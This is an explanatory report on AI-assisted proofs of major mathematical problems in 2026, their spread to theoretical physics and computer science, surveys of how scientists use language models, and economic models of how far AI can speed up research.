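| September | Solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up | OpenAI's agents |
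| 6 October | 722 manuscripts on open problems | An unreleased OpenAI model |
| 20 November | The Riemann hypothesis (1859) is true | Levent Alpöge with Anthropic's Claude |

Paul Erdős proposed a limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified AI's disproof of it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) cites the disproof as a significant contribution that AI made autonomously. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow that obeys them can become infinitely fast in a finite time. OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to show that it can.

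The October release was much larger, with 722 manuscripts. According to 机器之心's *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), they form 372 groups of related results in 17 areas, and about 60% of the groups came with proofs that a computer can check. One result concerns the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. Riemann conjectured that all its non-trivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. For more than a century, nobody could prove even that the real parts all stay below some fixed number less than 1. OpenAI's model proved that none is above 7/8.

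Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced the full result 45 days later. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) examines how much of mathematics AI has affected, ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to early December, more than in 1992–2025 combined, when no year had more than four.

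A ranking like this is useful because OpenAI published only its successes, from which readers can't work out a success rate. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton complained that the company had not explained how it chose the October problems or how often its attempts failed. The top 100 includes problems that nobody has solved, so it gives at least a rough idea of how far AI's progress has reached.

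### Why mathematics moved so quickly

Pinyan Lu, a computer scientist at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, argued at the Pujiang Innovation Forum in Shanghai on 13 September 2026 that a mathematical problem comes with everything needed to solve it. Nobody has to measure anything, for example, to learn whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. Once mathematicians have put a problem into formal language, Lu said, finding a proof becomes a search through a space with fixed rules, and computers search far better than people (澎湃新闻, *当数学堡垒被攻克，其他学科能否迎来AI突破时刻？*, 2026).

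Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding one. The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that move every point of space according to polynomial formulas. It held that if such a map multiplies every small volume by the same nonzero factor, other polynomials can reverse it. One can check a counterexample by calculating the factor and confirming that two different points land in the same place, so the map cannot be reversed. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

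Attempts are also cheap. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, puts the model usage needed to find all ten August solutions at roughly $2,000, or $200 each. That covers only the attempts that worked. According to a guess in the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI solved at most 1 to 5% of the conjectures it tried. At 5%, ten solutions take 200 attempts, and at 1% they take 1,000. If a failure costs as much as a success, the total is between $40,000 and $200,000, or $4,000 to $20,000 for each solved problem. Failures may well run longer than successes, but even several times that amount is little for a problem that has been open for decades. Outsiders can try too. The website Left to Solve invites people to run their own AI agents on 57,410 open problems and uses a proof checker to check the solutions.

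In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, the physicist Frank (2026) concludes that AI's success in mathematics has limited implications for the rest of science. He compares mathematics to chess, where machines also did well by applying formal rules step by step. The comparison understates what AI has done in mathematics. In *Proofs and Prompts*, Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and called the solutions deeply creative. Frank is more convincing when he writes that AI can help design an experiment but can't anticipate what a new and clever one will reveal.

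### How a computer checks a proof

Many of the 2026 proofs came in Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Here is a small example, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]⟩
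```

The first three lines state the theorem that if $m$ is twice some number $a$, and $n$ is twice some number $b$, then $m + n$ is twice some number $c$. The other lines prove this by setting $c$ to $a + b$ and using the rule that $2(a + b) = 2a + 2b$.

Lean expands this into a longer chain of elementary steps and passes them to its kernel, a small program that accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier results. An author who can't yet prove a step may write "sorry" in its place. Lean provisionally accepts the file but records the gap. Anyone checking a finished proof therefore looks for remaining gaps and lists the axioms the theorem depends on. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports a "sorry" count of zero for the ten August results.

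The Riemann proof got a more thorough check because Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with only a four-page note. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes running it on servers at the University of Waterloo. Every file compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel accepted the whole proof again in a second run. Because the kernel could contain a mistake, he also used an independently written one, which accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and results the theorems rely on.

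None of these checks can show that the formal statement means what people think it means. If the example above let $a$ and $b$ be fractions, every whole number would count as even. The theorem would still pass, but it would be uninteresting. A person therefore has to read the statement and its definitions. That is far less work than reading the proof, particularly for the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean's users had already written and vetted a formal statement of it.

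A verified proof can still be hard to understand. Rubinstein's draft guide is 265 pages long and relies on the Lean files to justify thirteen key statements. Other mathematicians can use a theorem as soon as they trust it, but they can't apply its method to a new problem until somebody works out how the method works. AI is helping mathematicians do this quickly. Five days after Alpöge's announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes similarly fast work on another of the October results, about a special kind of zero that number theorists had spent decades trying to rule out. Within a month, an undergraduate, Kevin Barreto, had a three-page proof.

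### The first results outside mathematics

The table gives early results in neighbouring fields and counts the transfer lag in calendar months from the unit distance disproof.

| Field | Result | Date in 2026 | Transfer lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | A formula for collisions between gluons | February | –3 |
| Theoretical computer science | A counterexample about routing goods through a network | July | 2 |
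| Cryptography | A result on encryption that uses high-dimensional grids | August | 3 |
| Particle physics | A candidate definition of the Standard Model on a grid | October | 5 |
| Quantum gravity | A proposed quantum theory of gravity | November | 6 |

The negative lag comes from work by Andrew Strominger of Harvard, Alexandru Lupsasca of OpenAI and others on gluons, the particles that bind quarks together. Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that Strominger picked a problem that physicists could pose clearly but that joint efforts had failed to solve. They had calculated by hand how small numbers of gluons behave, but the expressions became unmanageable as the number grew. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the expressions, found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. Another version of the model proved the formula in about 12 hours. The formula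 also matched the results of an established method that builds each case from smaller ones.

Whether AI reached physics before or after mathematics depends on which results are treated as comparable. The gluon formula answered a question that few people outside the field had heard of, while the unit distance conjecture was famous. If only famous problems count, the first physics result is the one from October, five months after the mathematics result. Measured from the 2025 Olympiad medals instead, the lag to the gluon formula is seven months, but Olympiad problems are set for school students.

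The spread to computer science is easier to date. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, dates the network counterexample to 23 July, and Slashdot quotes a Forbes report that lists quantum complexity and lattice cryptography among the subjects of the ten August results. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI separately published Lean proofs for a harder problem, showing that two classes of polynomials, VP and VNP, differ. Roughly, VP contains polynomials that a computer can evaluate efficiently, and VNP contains many that seem to need far more work. Ten weeks earlier, Lu had told the forum that AI was unlikely to solve the related problem of P versus NP soon by brute force. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that only AI readers had judged whether Anthropic's formal statements match the informal ones.

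These subjects are so close to mathematics that the lags partly reflect how people label problems. On 30 July, Philip Marathon announced a counterexample to a conjecture by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell about the maximum number of points where the forces from fixed electric charges cancel out. The result counts as mathematics in every list, but someone who classified it as physics could report a two-month lag.

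### Results in physics without an experiment

A "result" in physics can mean several things, because a theory can be free of contradictions and still be wrong about the world, whereas a correct proof in mathematics settles the question.

The October result concerns the Standard Model, a theory that experiments already support. It describes the known particles and three of the four fundamental forces, but physicists can define it exactly only where interactions are weak enough to treat as small corrections. One remedy is to replace continuous space and time with a grid. But the weak force treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently, and the obvious way to put a left-handed particle on the grid creates an unwanted right-handed partner. A technique called overlap fermions removes the partner, but part of the method had been missing for over 25 years.

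Nathaniel Craig, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and a visiting scientist at OpenAI, had a strategy for defining the Standard Model on a lattice but could not prove that it always worked. He describes his collaboration with GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*. According to the summary of his account in Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026), the model suggested how to carry a set of force fields onto finer and finer grids, showed that comparisons between them converge, and took the lead on the detailed proof. Three specialists reviewed it. Craig calls the construction "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice". He is still working out whether it has one of the properties a quantum theory needs, and it doesn't by itself define the theory in continuous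 space and time. For that he looks to OpenAI's recent proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the strong and weak forces, exists mathematically.

*An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) proposes a quantum version of Einstein's theory of gravity for empty space. Chandrasekaran works at Stanford and on OpenAI's reasoning team. VentureBeat reports that he used about 400 million tokens (word fragments) working with Astra.

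Chandrasekaran's argument concerns a causal diamond, the region of space and time between a flash of light spreading out from one event and the light converging on a later one. The outgoing and converging light meet at a surface called the corner. He defines a clock by how far along their paths the outgoing rays get before they reach the corner. Gravitational waves slow the spreading of the rays, so the rays take longer to reach a corner of a given size. A maximum clock reading therefore limits both the corner's area and the gravitational waves inside the diamond. He argues that only a finite number of independent quantum states fit under that limit, and that areas come in discrete steps.

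Six days later, Mogni (2026), in *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"*, disputed two steps. The first objection is that quantum fluctuations lengthen the clock reading even when there are no waves, and the uncertainty principle prevents them from all being small at once. For a simplified version of the theory, Mogni proves that when a ray is divided into intervals, the minimum effect grows at least with the square of their number. In continuous space, where a ray can be divided without end, the reading would therefore exceed any limit and no states would be left. Mogni leaves open whether the full theory avoids this problem. The second objection is that the argument for a finite number of states may be circular, because one of its sums is finite only if the number of states already is.

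Writing the proof in Lean would have exposed such gaps at once, because those steps would have failed the kernel's check. But physicists would first need to define the theory's objects formally, and they have not settled what those objects are.

Even a flawless derivation would not show that nature follows the theory. The steps in area should be around $10^{-70}$ square metres, far too small for any instrument to detect. Chandrasekaran shows that the theory reproduces Einstein's equations at low energies, the standard formula for the entropy of a black hole, and a small correction to that formula that the physicist Ashoke Sen had found by another method. These tests are necessary, but all the answers were known in advance, so passing them supports the theory less than predicting a new result would. The Navier–Stokes result is similarly limited because it shows what the equations allow, while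 real water consists of molecules and never flows infinitely fast.

### Why biology and materials science may take longer

At the Pujiang forum, researchers in the experimental sciences said that AI was already helping with calculation and summarising knowledge, but did not yet seem to be the key to breakthroughs. Kejun Ying, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, attributed this to measurement, saying that symbols can represent mathematics almost completely, but natural science depends on what people can measure. Most of biology has no data as complete as the atomic coordinates AlphaFold learned from. Single-cell sequencing, for example, records how active each gene in a cell is at one moment. Ying compared giving a model this data to giving it the number of times each letter appears in a book instead of the text.

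A single snapshot of a cell provides little information. Biologists can learn more by disabling a gene and measuring again, but each added condition requires another experiment, and there are far too many combinations of genes to test them all.

Biologists also have little data on how a change in a molecule affects cells, tissues and organs, though they have plenty on single molecules and on the health of whole populations. A model might therefore learn from health records that a genetic variant accompanies a disease, and predict how the variant alters a protein, but have almost no evidence of how the protein change and the disease are connected. Yajie Zhao of Changping Laboratory said that most large genetic studies still find only simple associations, and that many of AI's "discoveries" look obvious to biologists.

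In materials science, the delay comes after the prediction. Cheng Qian of Suzhou Laboratory pointed out that a material can take decades to go from theoretical design to industrial production. Graphene has been around for more than twenty years and still faces many obstacles to mature use. A model that proposes a thousand promising compounds in an afternoon does little to shorten this process if a laboratory needs weeks to make each one.

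Some of the standards at the forum were much stricter than those people apply to mathematics. Zhao's test for an AI moment in the life sciences is that deaths from malignant tumours fall by an order of magnitude. Such a fall would come closer to the end of a productivity lag, when a discovery has had practical effects. Nobody judged the Riemann proof by its practical effects, and a comparable event in biology would be AI proposing an unknown mechanism and an experiment confirming it. By an even looser standard, biology was ahead of mathematics, since AlphaFold predicted protein structures accurately more than five years before the unit distance result.

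Linfeng Zhang, founder of DP Technology, agreed at the forum that AI gets too little feedback from the real world, but thinks people can fix this. He proposed automated laboratories that run many experiments at once, and a formal language for scientific reasoning that would do for science what Lean does for mathematics. Since scientific evidence is rarely conclusive, the language would have to handle probabilities.

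Automated laboratories are more promising than a formal language for science. Robots can make and test samples in parallel all night, but they can't make cells divide faster or shorten a trial that follows patients for five years. A formal language could catch conclusions that don't follow from the evidence, but its proof checker couldn't detect a contaminated sample. Even the optimists at the forum expected progress to take years. Qian hoped that AI could cut the time needed to prepare a new material from decades to three to five years, and Shuangjia Zheng of Shanghai Jiao Tong University expected a wave of approved AI-designed drugs between 2030 and 2035.

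### Was the capability ever narrow?

A better argument for rapid spread is that a general model may not have to learn a new field before it can be used there. Physicists who moved into biology in the 1940s had to learn a new science. Auffinger (2026), a mathematician who has spent much of the past decade talking to scientists in other fields, writes in *Open problems, open mathematics* that physicists and computer scientists share much of his language, but that the barriers between mathematics and biology are "an order of magnitude higher". A language model has already been trained on the literature of all these fields, so a researcher may need only a suitable problem and a way to check the answer to use it in a new one.

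The gluon formula supports the view that the models' ability was not confined to mathematics, because this physics result came three months before the first famous mathematical one. The models also did not need retraining for each subject, whereas a protein model would have to be retrained to work on alloys.

For every problem the models solved outside mathematics, an expert could state the question precisely and other experts could assess the answer by reasoning alone. None of the problems required a model to choose what to measure, notice a faulty instrument or make sense of conflicting data. The capability seems to extend to many subjects but only to this type of work, so success in theoretical physics is weak evidence about experimental physics and even weaker evidence about ecology.

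Specialists also helped spread the capability to their own fields. Lupsasca, Craig and Chandrasekaran are all physicists with positions at OpenAI, which gave them early access to strong models, and each knew which problem to try. Varian had likewise hired a chemist to find out what its spectrometers could do for chemistry. AI's strength in mathematics may have reached theoretical physics early partly because OpenAI recruited theoretical physicists. If so, an AI laboratory that hires biologists could shorten the lag in biology.

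How much hiring helps depends on how long the experiment takes. A test of whether a molecule binds to a protein can take days, so a biologist working with a strong model could go through many rounds of proposals and corrections in a year. If a question requires a long clinical trial, the same biologist would get only one round in several years, however good the model's proposal was.

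## Where language models speed up research and where they do not

Few scientists who use language models are trying to settle a famous conjecture. In the autumn of 2026, three studies examined what they use the models for. Codreanu and colleagues used records from Google's Gemini, and Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, used messages to ChatGPT. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers Claude and Claude Code, a version for programming.

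| Study | Published | Records of use | Scientists surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Google DeepMind and MIT | September 2026 | About 15 million interactions, and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models | More than 600 |
| OpenAI | November 2026 | More than 580,000 messages from 1,819 scientists | 251 |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | 207,049 sessions | 528 |

Each company was studying its own product. Google worked with MIT researchers, but OpenAI employs or pays all three of the ChatGPT paper's authors.

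Outsiders also can't check how the companies classified the conversations. To protect privacy, OpenAI and Anthropic had software sort them into categories, and their researchers saw only the results. 박정환 (2026), in *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*, a Korean summary of the Anthropic study, reports that in a test on 5,000 invented conversations, Anthropic's software picked the right scientific field 83% of the time but the right task only 69% of the time. The results by field are therefore more reliable than those for single tasks. Ai2's *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?* had earlier criticised company reports for sharing only aggregate figures, and Ai2 released the full text of more than 250,000 queries to its own research tools.

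### Mostly reading, writing and data analysis

In the ChatGPT study, reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's research messages. Anthropic compared how Claude is used with SciNet's estimates of the time researchers spend on each kind of work. SciNet is a catalogue of 7,262 research tasks, and a language model helped to build it.

| Activity | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
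|---|---|---|---|
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Scientists surveyed by Anthropic ranked ideas first and data gathering second in importance for new discoveries. These are the two activities in the table that make up a smaller share of Claude use than of research time.

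Some fields use the tools far more than others. Computer scientists are 4.3% of the world's researchers but account for 32.7% of the research sessions in Claude Code. AI and machine learning researchers are 1.2% of researchers and account for 15.2% of the sessions. Chemists and medical researchers use Claude less than expected for their numbers. In almost every science, though, computational researchers are heavy users, including computational biologists and computational linguists.

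Anthropic had a language model compare research tasks in pairs and judge which AI could do better, then ranked the tasks from the results. Tasks in the top fifth, such as plotting data, made up about twice as large a share of Claude sessions as they did of research time, and about four times as large a share of Claude Code sessions. Hardly anyone used Claude for tasks in the bottom fifth, such as purifying mixtures in a laboratory.

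According to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a task's place in this ranking depended mostly on how well it suits reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding answers that pass a check (correlation 0.78). This fits AI's early success in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. But language models produced most of the study's key measures, so part of the correlation may come from the same assumptions affecting both measures. The figures for actual use are better evidence, because scientists chose the tasks themselves.

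Scientists also use AI other than language models. The inventory by Codreanu and colleagues covers specialised models for protein structure, new materials, weather and much else. Surveyed scientists used such models about as much as they used coding assistants. They used language models for general analysis, programming and manuscript preparation, and specialised models to predict, generate or classify data within a field.

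Codreanu and colleagues call the two kinds of model complements. The division of labour makes this plausible, but tools that do separate jobs may also be unrelated. A better test would be whether laboratories use specialised models more after they get a stronger language model. If they do, language models could shorten the transfer lag for specialised models too, for example by writing the code an ecologist needs to run a model from another field.

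### Time saved and time spent checking

Scientists in the Google survey said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that means doing in 33 hours what used to take 40, a gain of about 21%. OpenAI's participants reported a much larger gain, estimating that the same work, at the same quality, would have taken about 1.9 times as long without AI. That would be a saving of 36 hours if it applied to a whole 40-hour week.

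The two estimates are compatible if OpenAI's participants were thinking only of work they did with AI. About eight hours a week of such work, at 1.9 times the usual speed, would save seven hours. The surveys asked different people different questions, so this is only a possible explanation.

The estimated gain also varied by task. 智东西 (2026), in *科学家拿AI干什么？OpenAI新报告揭秘*, reports that without AI, work on research software would have taken 2.83 times as long, and research management 1.35 times as long.

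All of these figures are the scientists' own guesses. 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who doubts them because people, especially AI enthusiasts, are poor judges of their own productivity. OpenAI's participants had signed up for free access to ChatGPT, so they were probably keener on AI than most of their colleagues. A more convincing study would measure the output of similar laboratories with and without AI. Aidan Toner-Rodgers's 2024 paper seemed to do this for materials science, but MIT, his own institution, later disavowed it.

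Checking the output of language models uses up some of the time they save. In OpenAI's survey, the most common difficulty, named by 45.4% of respondents, was the time needed to check and correct output. Scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its work after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request called for more scientific expertise. Codreanu and colleagues also found that scientists spend a lot of time on verification. It is unclear whether people subtract that time when they estimate how much time AI saves them.

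AI can increase the amount of research scientists do even if it only speeds up their other work. SciNet estimates that researchers spend 63.4% of their working time on duties other than research, such as teaching and reviewing. In a 40-hour week, that leaves 14.6 hours for research. If AI cut the time spent on other duties by a tenth and a scientist used the saved time for research, research time would rise by 17%. Scientists in the Google survey put most of the time they saved back into research. However, some of these ways of saving time may be unwelcome. More than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, though many journals restrict or forbid its use in peer review.

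### A limit on the gain

Suppose a chemistry project takes 100 hours, of which 40 are physical work at the bench. If AI does everything else instantly, the project takes 40 hours, and the chemist can finish 2.5 projects in the time that one used to take. In general, if a share $s$ of research time cannot be shortened and AI makes the rest $k$ times as fast, the gain is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{s + (1-s)/k}$$

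As $k$ grows, the gain approaches $1/s$ but never exceeds it. With $s = 0.4$, AI that is ten times as fast as a person gives a gain of 2.2, and AI a hundred times as fast gives just under 2.5. The second system is far more capable, but the chemist's output is only 13% higher than with the first.

The same rule helps interpret OpenAI's survey, which asked scientists to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI. About 22% expected AI to cut this to three years or less. They can be right only if at most three of the ten years are work or waiting that AI can't shorten. The share who expected so large a cut was 31% in mathematics and statistics but only 10% in engineering.

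The $1/s$ limit assumes that every discovery needs a fixed amount of bench work. That may be too strict. A good computer prediction can make an experiment unnecessary, as AlphaFold's did for the laboratory studying fertilisation in zebrafish. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, allows for such substitution. In his model, a laboratory has a fixed budget and divides it between people and machines so as to make progress as fast as possible. The result depends on three things:

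- $\gamma$, the share of research tasks that AI can perform.
- AI's productivity at those tasks. Combined with its price, this gives $C$, the amount of work that a dollar spent on AI buys, compared with a dollar spent on a researcher.
- $\theta$, the strength of bottlenecks. It is always negative, and the further it is below zero, the less a surplus of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another.

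Dividing Jones's formula for the rate of progress by the same formula with no AI leaves the gain:

$$\text{gain} = \left[\gamma\, C^{\theta/(1-\theta)} + (1-\gamma)\right]^{(1-\theta)/\theta}$$

AI's productivity here, $C$, is an average over all the tasks it performs, with extra weight on those it does less well. A system that is excellent at most of its tasks and mediocre at a few therefore has a lower $C$ than it would under an ordinary average.

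The table gives the formula's limiting cases. The numbers are for a field where 40% of the work is physical, so $\gamma = 0.6$. They use Anthropic's assumption that AI costs about a sixteenth as much as a researcher for the same work.

| Bottlenecks | AI costs nothing | AI costs a sixteenth as much |
|---|---|---|
| Strict ($\theta \to -\infty$) | $1/(1-\gamma)$ = 2.5 | $1/(1-\gamma+\gamma/C)$ = 2.3 |
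| Moderate ($\theta = -1$) | $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ = 6.25 | 3.3 |
| Very weak ($\theta \to 0$) | No limit | $C^{\gamma}$ = 5.2 |

The top left cell is the $1/s$ rule, since $1-\gamma$ is the share of the work that AI can't do. If AI can perform every task, $\gamma$ is 1 and there is no bottleneck, so the gain is $C$, about 16.

With moderate bottlenecks and free AI, the laboratory gains a factor of $1/s$ twice. It can move its whole budget to bench work and do 2.5 times as much of it. It also has unlimited analysis and planning, which in this model makes each hour at the bench worth 2.5 times as much. Whether the second gain is real depends on the science. Better planning may spare a chemist many failed reactions, but a drug company still has to run the trials that regulators require.

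Jones also shows that a 1% improvement in AI raises the rate of progress by about 1% times AI's share of the research budget. In the moderate case in the table, that share is 27%, so a 1% improvement makes progress about 0.27% faster. As AI improves, the laboratory spends a smaller share of its budget on AI and a larger share on the bench work that still limits progress, so each further improvement adds less.

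All of this depends on the outcome in question. Jones's examples range from finding a protein's structure to developing a new drug for a particular cancer to lengthening human life. AlphaFold's $\gamma$ is close to 1 for predicting a structure, because it performs nearly all the tasks involved, but low for making a drug, because it performs only a small share of that work. Economists who agree about the technology can therefore find either a great success or almost no effect, depending on which outcome they study.

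### Gains by field

Anthropic's report uses its own economic model to estimate how much more research each field could produce on the same budget in three scenarios. The first assumes that researchers everywhere use current AI as fully as they can, which would automate 27% to 52% of their hours, depending on the field. The second assumes that AI automates 75% of non-physical work, and the third that it automates all non-physical work. The figures below come from 新智元 and from Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026).

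| Field | Current AI, fully adopted | 75% of non-physical work automated | All non-physical work automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 | about 7 | 15–16 |
| Computer science | 1.96 | nearly 8 | 15–16 |
| Chemistry | 1.41 | 2–3 | 3–4 |

Language models can speed up research in biology and materials science by at most as much as in chemistry, because researchers in all three fields spend around 40% of their time on physical work. In most fields the share is about 4%.

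Current AI also helps little in some fields that involve little laboratory work. The arts have the lowest gain in the first scenario, 1.35, because their research relies on interpretation, which is hard to train a model to do when nobody can automatically check the answers. The third scenario assumes AI has overcome this, and the arts and computer science both have gains of 15 or 16. A historian and a chemist may therefore gain about the same from AI today but very different amounts as it improves.

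The 16-fold ceiling comes from the price of AI. Anthropic assumes that an hour of a researcher's work costs $95, and that AI needs 0.2 hours at $30 an hour to replace it. AI therefore costs $6 for each $95 of labour it replaces, a ratio of 15.8. The ceiling is not a $1/s$ limit, so it doesn't imply that about 6% of computer science can't be automated.

A field can get close to that ceiling only if its research involves almost no physical work. In Jones's formula with $\theta = -1$, a 4% physical share would reduce the gain from 15.8 to 12.6. If Anthropic's model works the same way, the fields with gains of 15 or more must have physical shares below 1%.

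Anthropic's three- to four-fold gain for chemistry exceeds the strict limit of 2.5, so Anthropic must be assuming that researchers can partly make up for scarce bench work with more of everything else. Jones's formula with $\theta = -1$ gives 3.2 to 3.5 for the laboratory sciences, whose physical shares range from 38% to 41%, so a moderate bottleneck would produce the published figures.

The second scenario supports the same conclusion. If people did a quarter of the work in computer science at their old speed, the strict limit would be 4, and Anthropic's figure is nearly twice that. The formula with $\theta = -1$ gives 5.2, or 8.4 if AI also does half of the remaining quarter. Anthropic's figure would therefore fit if AI did slightly less than half of that quarter, which is plausible given what current models can do.

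The moderate bottleneck is a strong assumption about laboratories. At a gain of 3.3, a chemistry laboratory would spend 73% of its budget on bench work instead of 40%, so it would do 1.8 times as much. To make 3.3 times as many discoveries, it would have to use 45% less bench work for each one. If AI can't reduce the bench work per discovery, the gain is 2.3.

Cheaper AI wouldn't help chemists much either. Halving its price would double the gain in a field with no physical work, but would raise the chemists' gain only from 3.3 to 3.9. A robot that did some of the bench work would raise $\gamma$. If automated laboratories cut the physical share from 40% to 20%, the gain with $\theta = -1$ would rise from 3.3 to 6.2, even at the present price of AI.

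As Radar Digital notes, the model doesn't fully account for equipment and materials, which could matter a lot. Suppose a laboratory spends half its budget on instruments and chemicals, and 40% of its labour is physical. AI can save only on the remaining 30% of the budget, so under the strict rule the gain can't exceed a factor of about 1.4.

The gains are also measured in discoveries per dollar, not in how soon a discovery arrives. A biologist can use the money AI saves to run three experiments at once, but each takes as long as before. A field could therefore triple its output while the wait for any particular result hardly changed. The waiting time may matter more than the gain per dollar for the adoption and productivity lags in the historical cases.

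### Choosing what to test

When hypotheses become easier to generate but tests stay expensive, untested hypotheses accumulate, as scientists in the Google survey reported. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics, where a program can generate a huge number of candidate solutions and check each with very little effort. In biomedicine, a test is slow and expensive, and its result may settle only part of the question. An AI that is wrong thousands of times can therefore still be useful in mathematics, but in biology it has to be right fairly often. So AI would help laboratories most if it were good at choosing what to test.

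In OpenAI's study, 68% of scientists sent ChatGPT at least three messages to develop ideas. The scientist usually supplied the starting point, which was a specific question in about 35% of these messages and an idea for ChatGPT to refine in another 36%. Only about 23% asked ChatGPT to propose the research question. Chris Liao, the study's lead author, says nobody yet knows how many of ChatGPT's ideas end up in published papers.

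In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) gave AI systems sets of five related papers and asked for a new research idea based on each set, often with instructions to be highly original. The systems produced 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas. Tang and Yang mapped the ideas so that similar ones were close together, as Hao and colleagues had done with papers. On average, the AI's ideas were 7.5% closer to one another than human papers in the same area were. Mathematics was the only one of 12 broad fields without this pattern.

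The AI's ideas also stayed closer to the five papers they started from, at an average distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of those five. Part of this difference comes from the comparison itself, because people often cite a paper for one small detail while writing about something else. Comparing topic coverage partly avoids this problem. The AI's ideas covered 28.5% of the topics that scientists in the field wrote about most in the following year, while the human papers covered 36.5%.

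The ideas from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the strongest of the five language models in the experiment, were the most alike. This suggests that the narrowness was not simply due to weak models, although the other four were small. Newer models may do better, but there is still some reason to worry that AI will fill the queue for laboratory time with similar proposals. Scientists in the Google survey already reported a shift towards safer questions.

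AI therefore also requires complementary investment in people who can tell a promising proposal from a merely plausible one. Agrawal and colleagues model this with two kinds of scientist, ordinary ones and experts in AI. They treat AI as a better way to search through possible combinations, such as those of atoms in a molecule, and think it will help more in data-rich biology than in parts of physics where surprising observations are rare. People still have to explain odd results and weigh one aim against another. Experts gain more than ordinary scientists when AI improves, so the benefit to a field depends on how many experts it has.

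In an invented example, an improved model raises an expert's output from 2 to 3 times its pre-AI level, and an ordinary scientist's from 1.1 to 1.2 times. Average output then rises by 16% (from 1.19 to 1.38) in a field where one scientist in ten is an expert, and by 35% (from 1.55 to 2.10) in a field where half are. If everyone in both fields got the model on the same day, a survey of how many scientists had access to it would show no difference between the fields.

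An AI expert from outside a field may still not know which of the field's questions matter. The physicist Matthew Schwartz used Claude to build BootLoops, a set of tools for exact calculations, and Claude found uses for them in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the first of these connections were often correct but of little scientific interest. Schwartz then worked with specialists in those fields, who steered the tools towards questions their colleagues cared about. The transfer lag to ecology was very short if the first correct calculation counts as a working use, but longer if the result must also interest ecologists.

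## Whether past lags can forecast the spread of AI

Steam took more than a century to make a large difference to British productivity, while AI's strength in mathematics spread to theoretical physics within months. Forecasts for AI based on these two cases would differ greatly. Economists have compared several technologies to look for a more general pattern.

### Steam, electricity and computing side by side

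Edquist and Henrekson counted the years from each invention to a clear rise in productivity growth.

| Starting point | Years until productivity growth rose |
|---|---|
| Newcomen's steam engine | about 140 |
| Watt's steam engine | 85 or 90 |
| High-pressure steam engine | no more than 40–50 |
| Electricity | 40–50 |
| Computing | 40–50 |

The apparent fifty-year lag in the last three rows gives different forecasts for AI depending on when the count starts. Even steam fits the pattern only if the count starts with high-pressure engines, around 1800. For AI, the forecast is 2006 if the count starts with the 1956 workshop that gave the field its name, 2036 if it starts with the 1986 article on back-propagation, and 2072 if it starts with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

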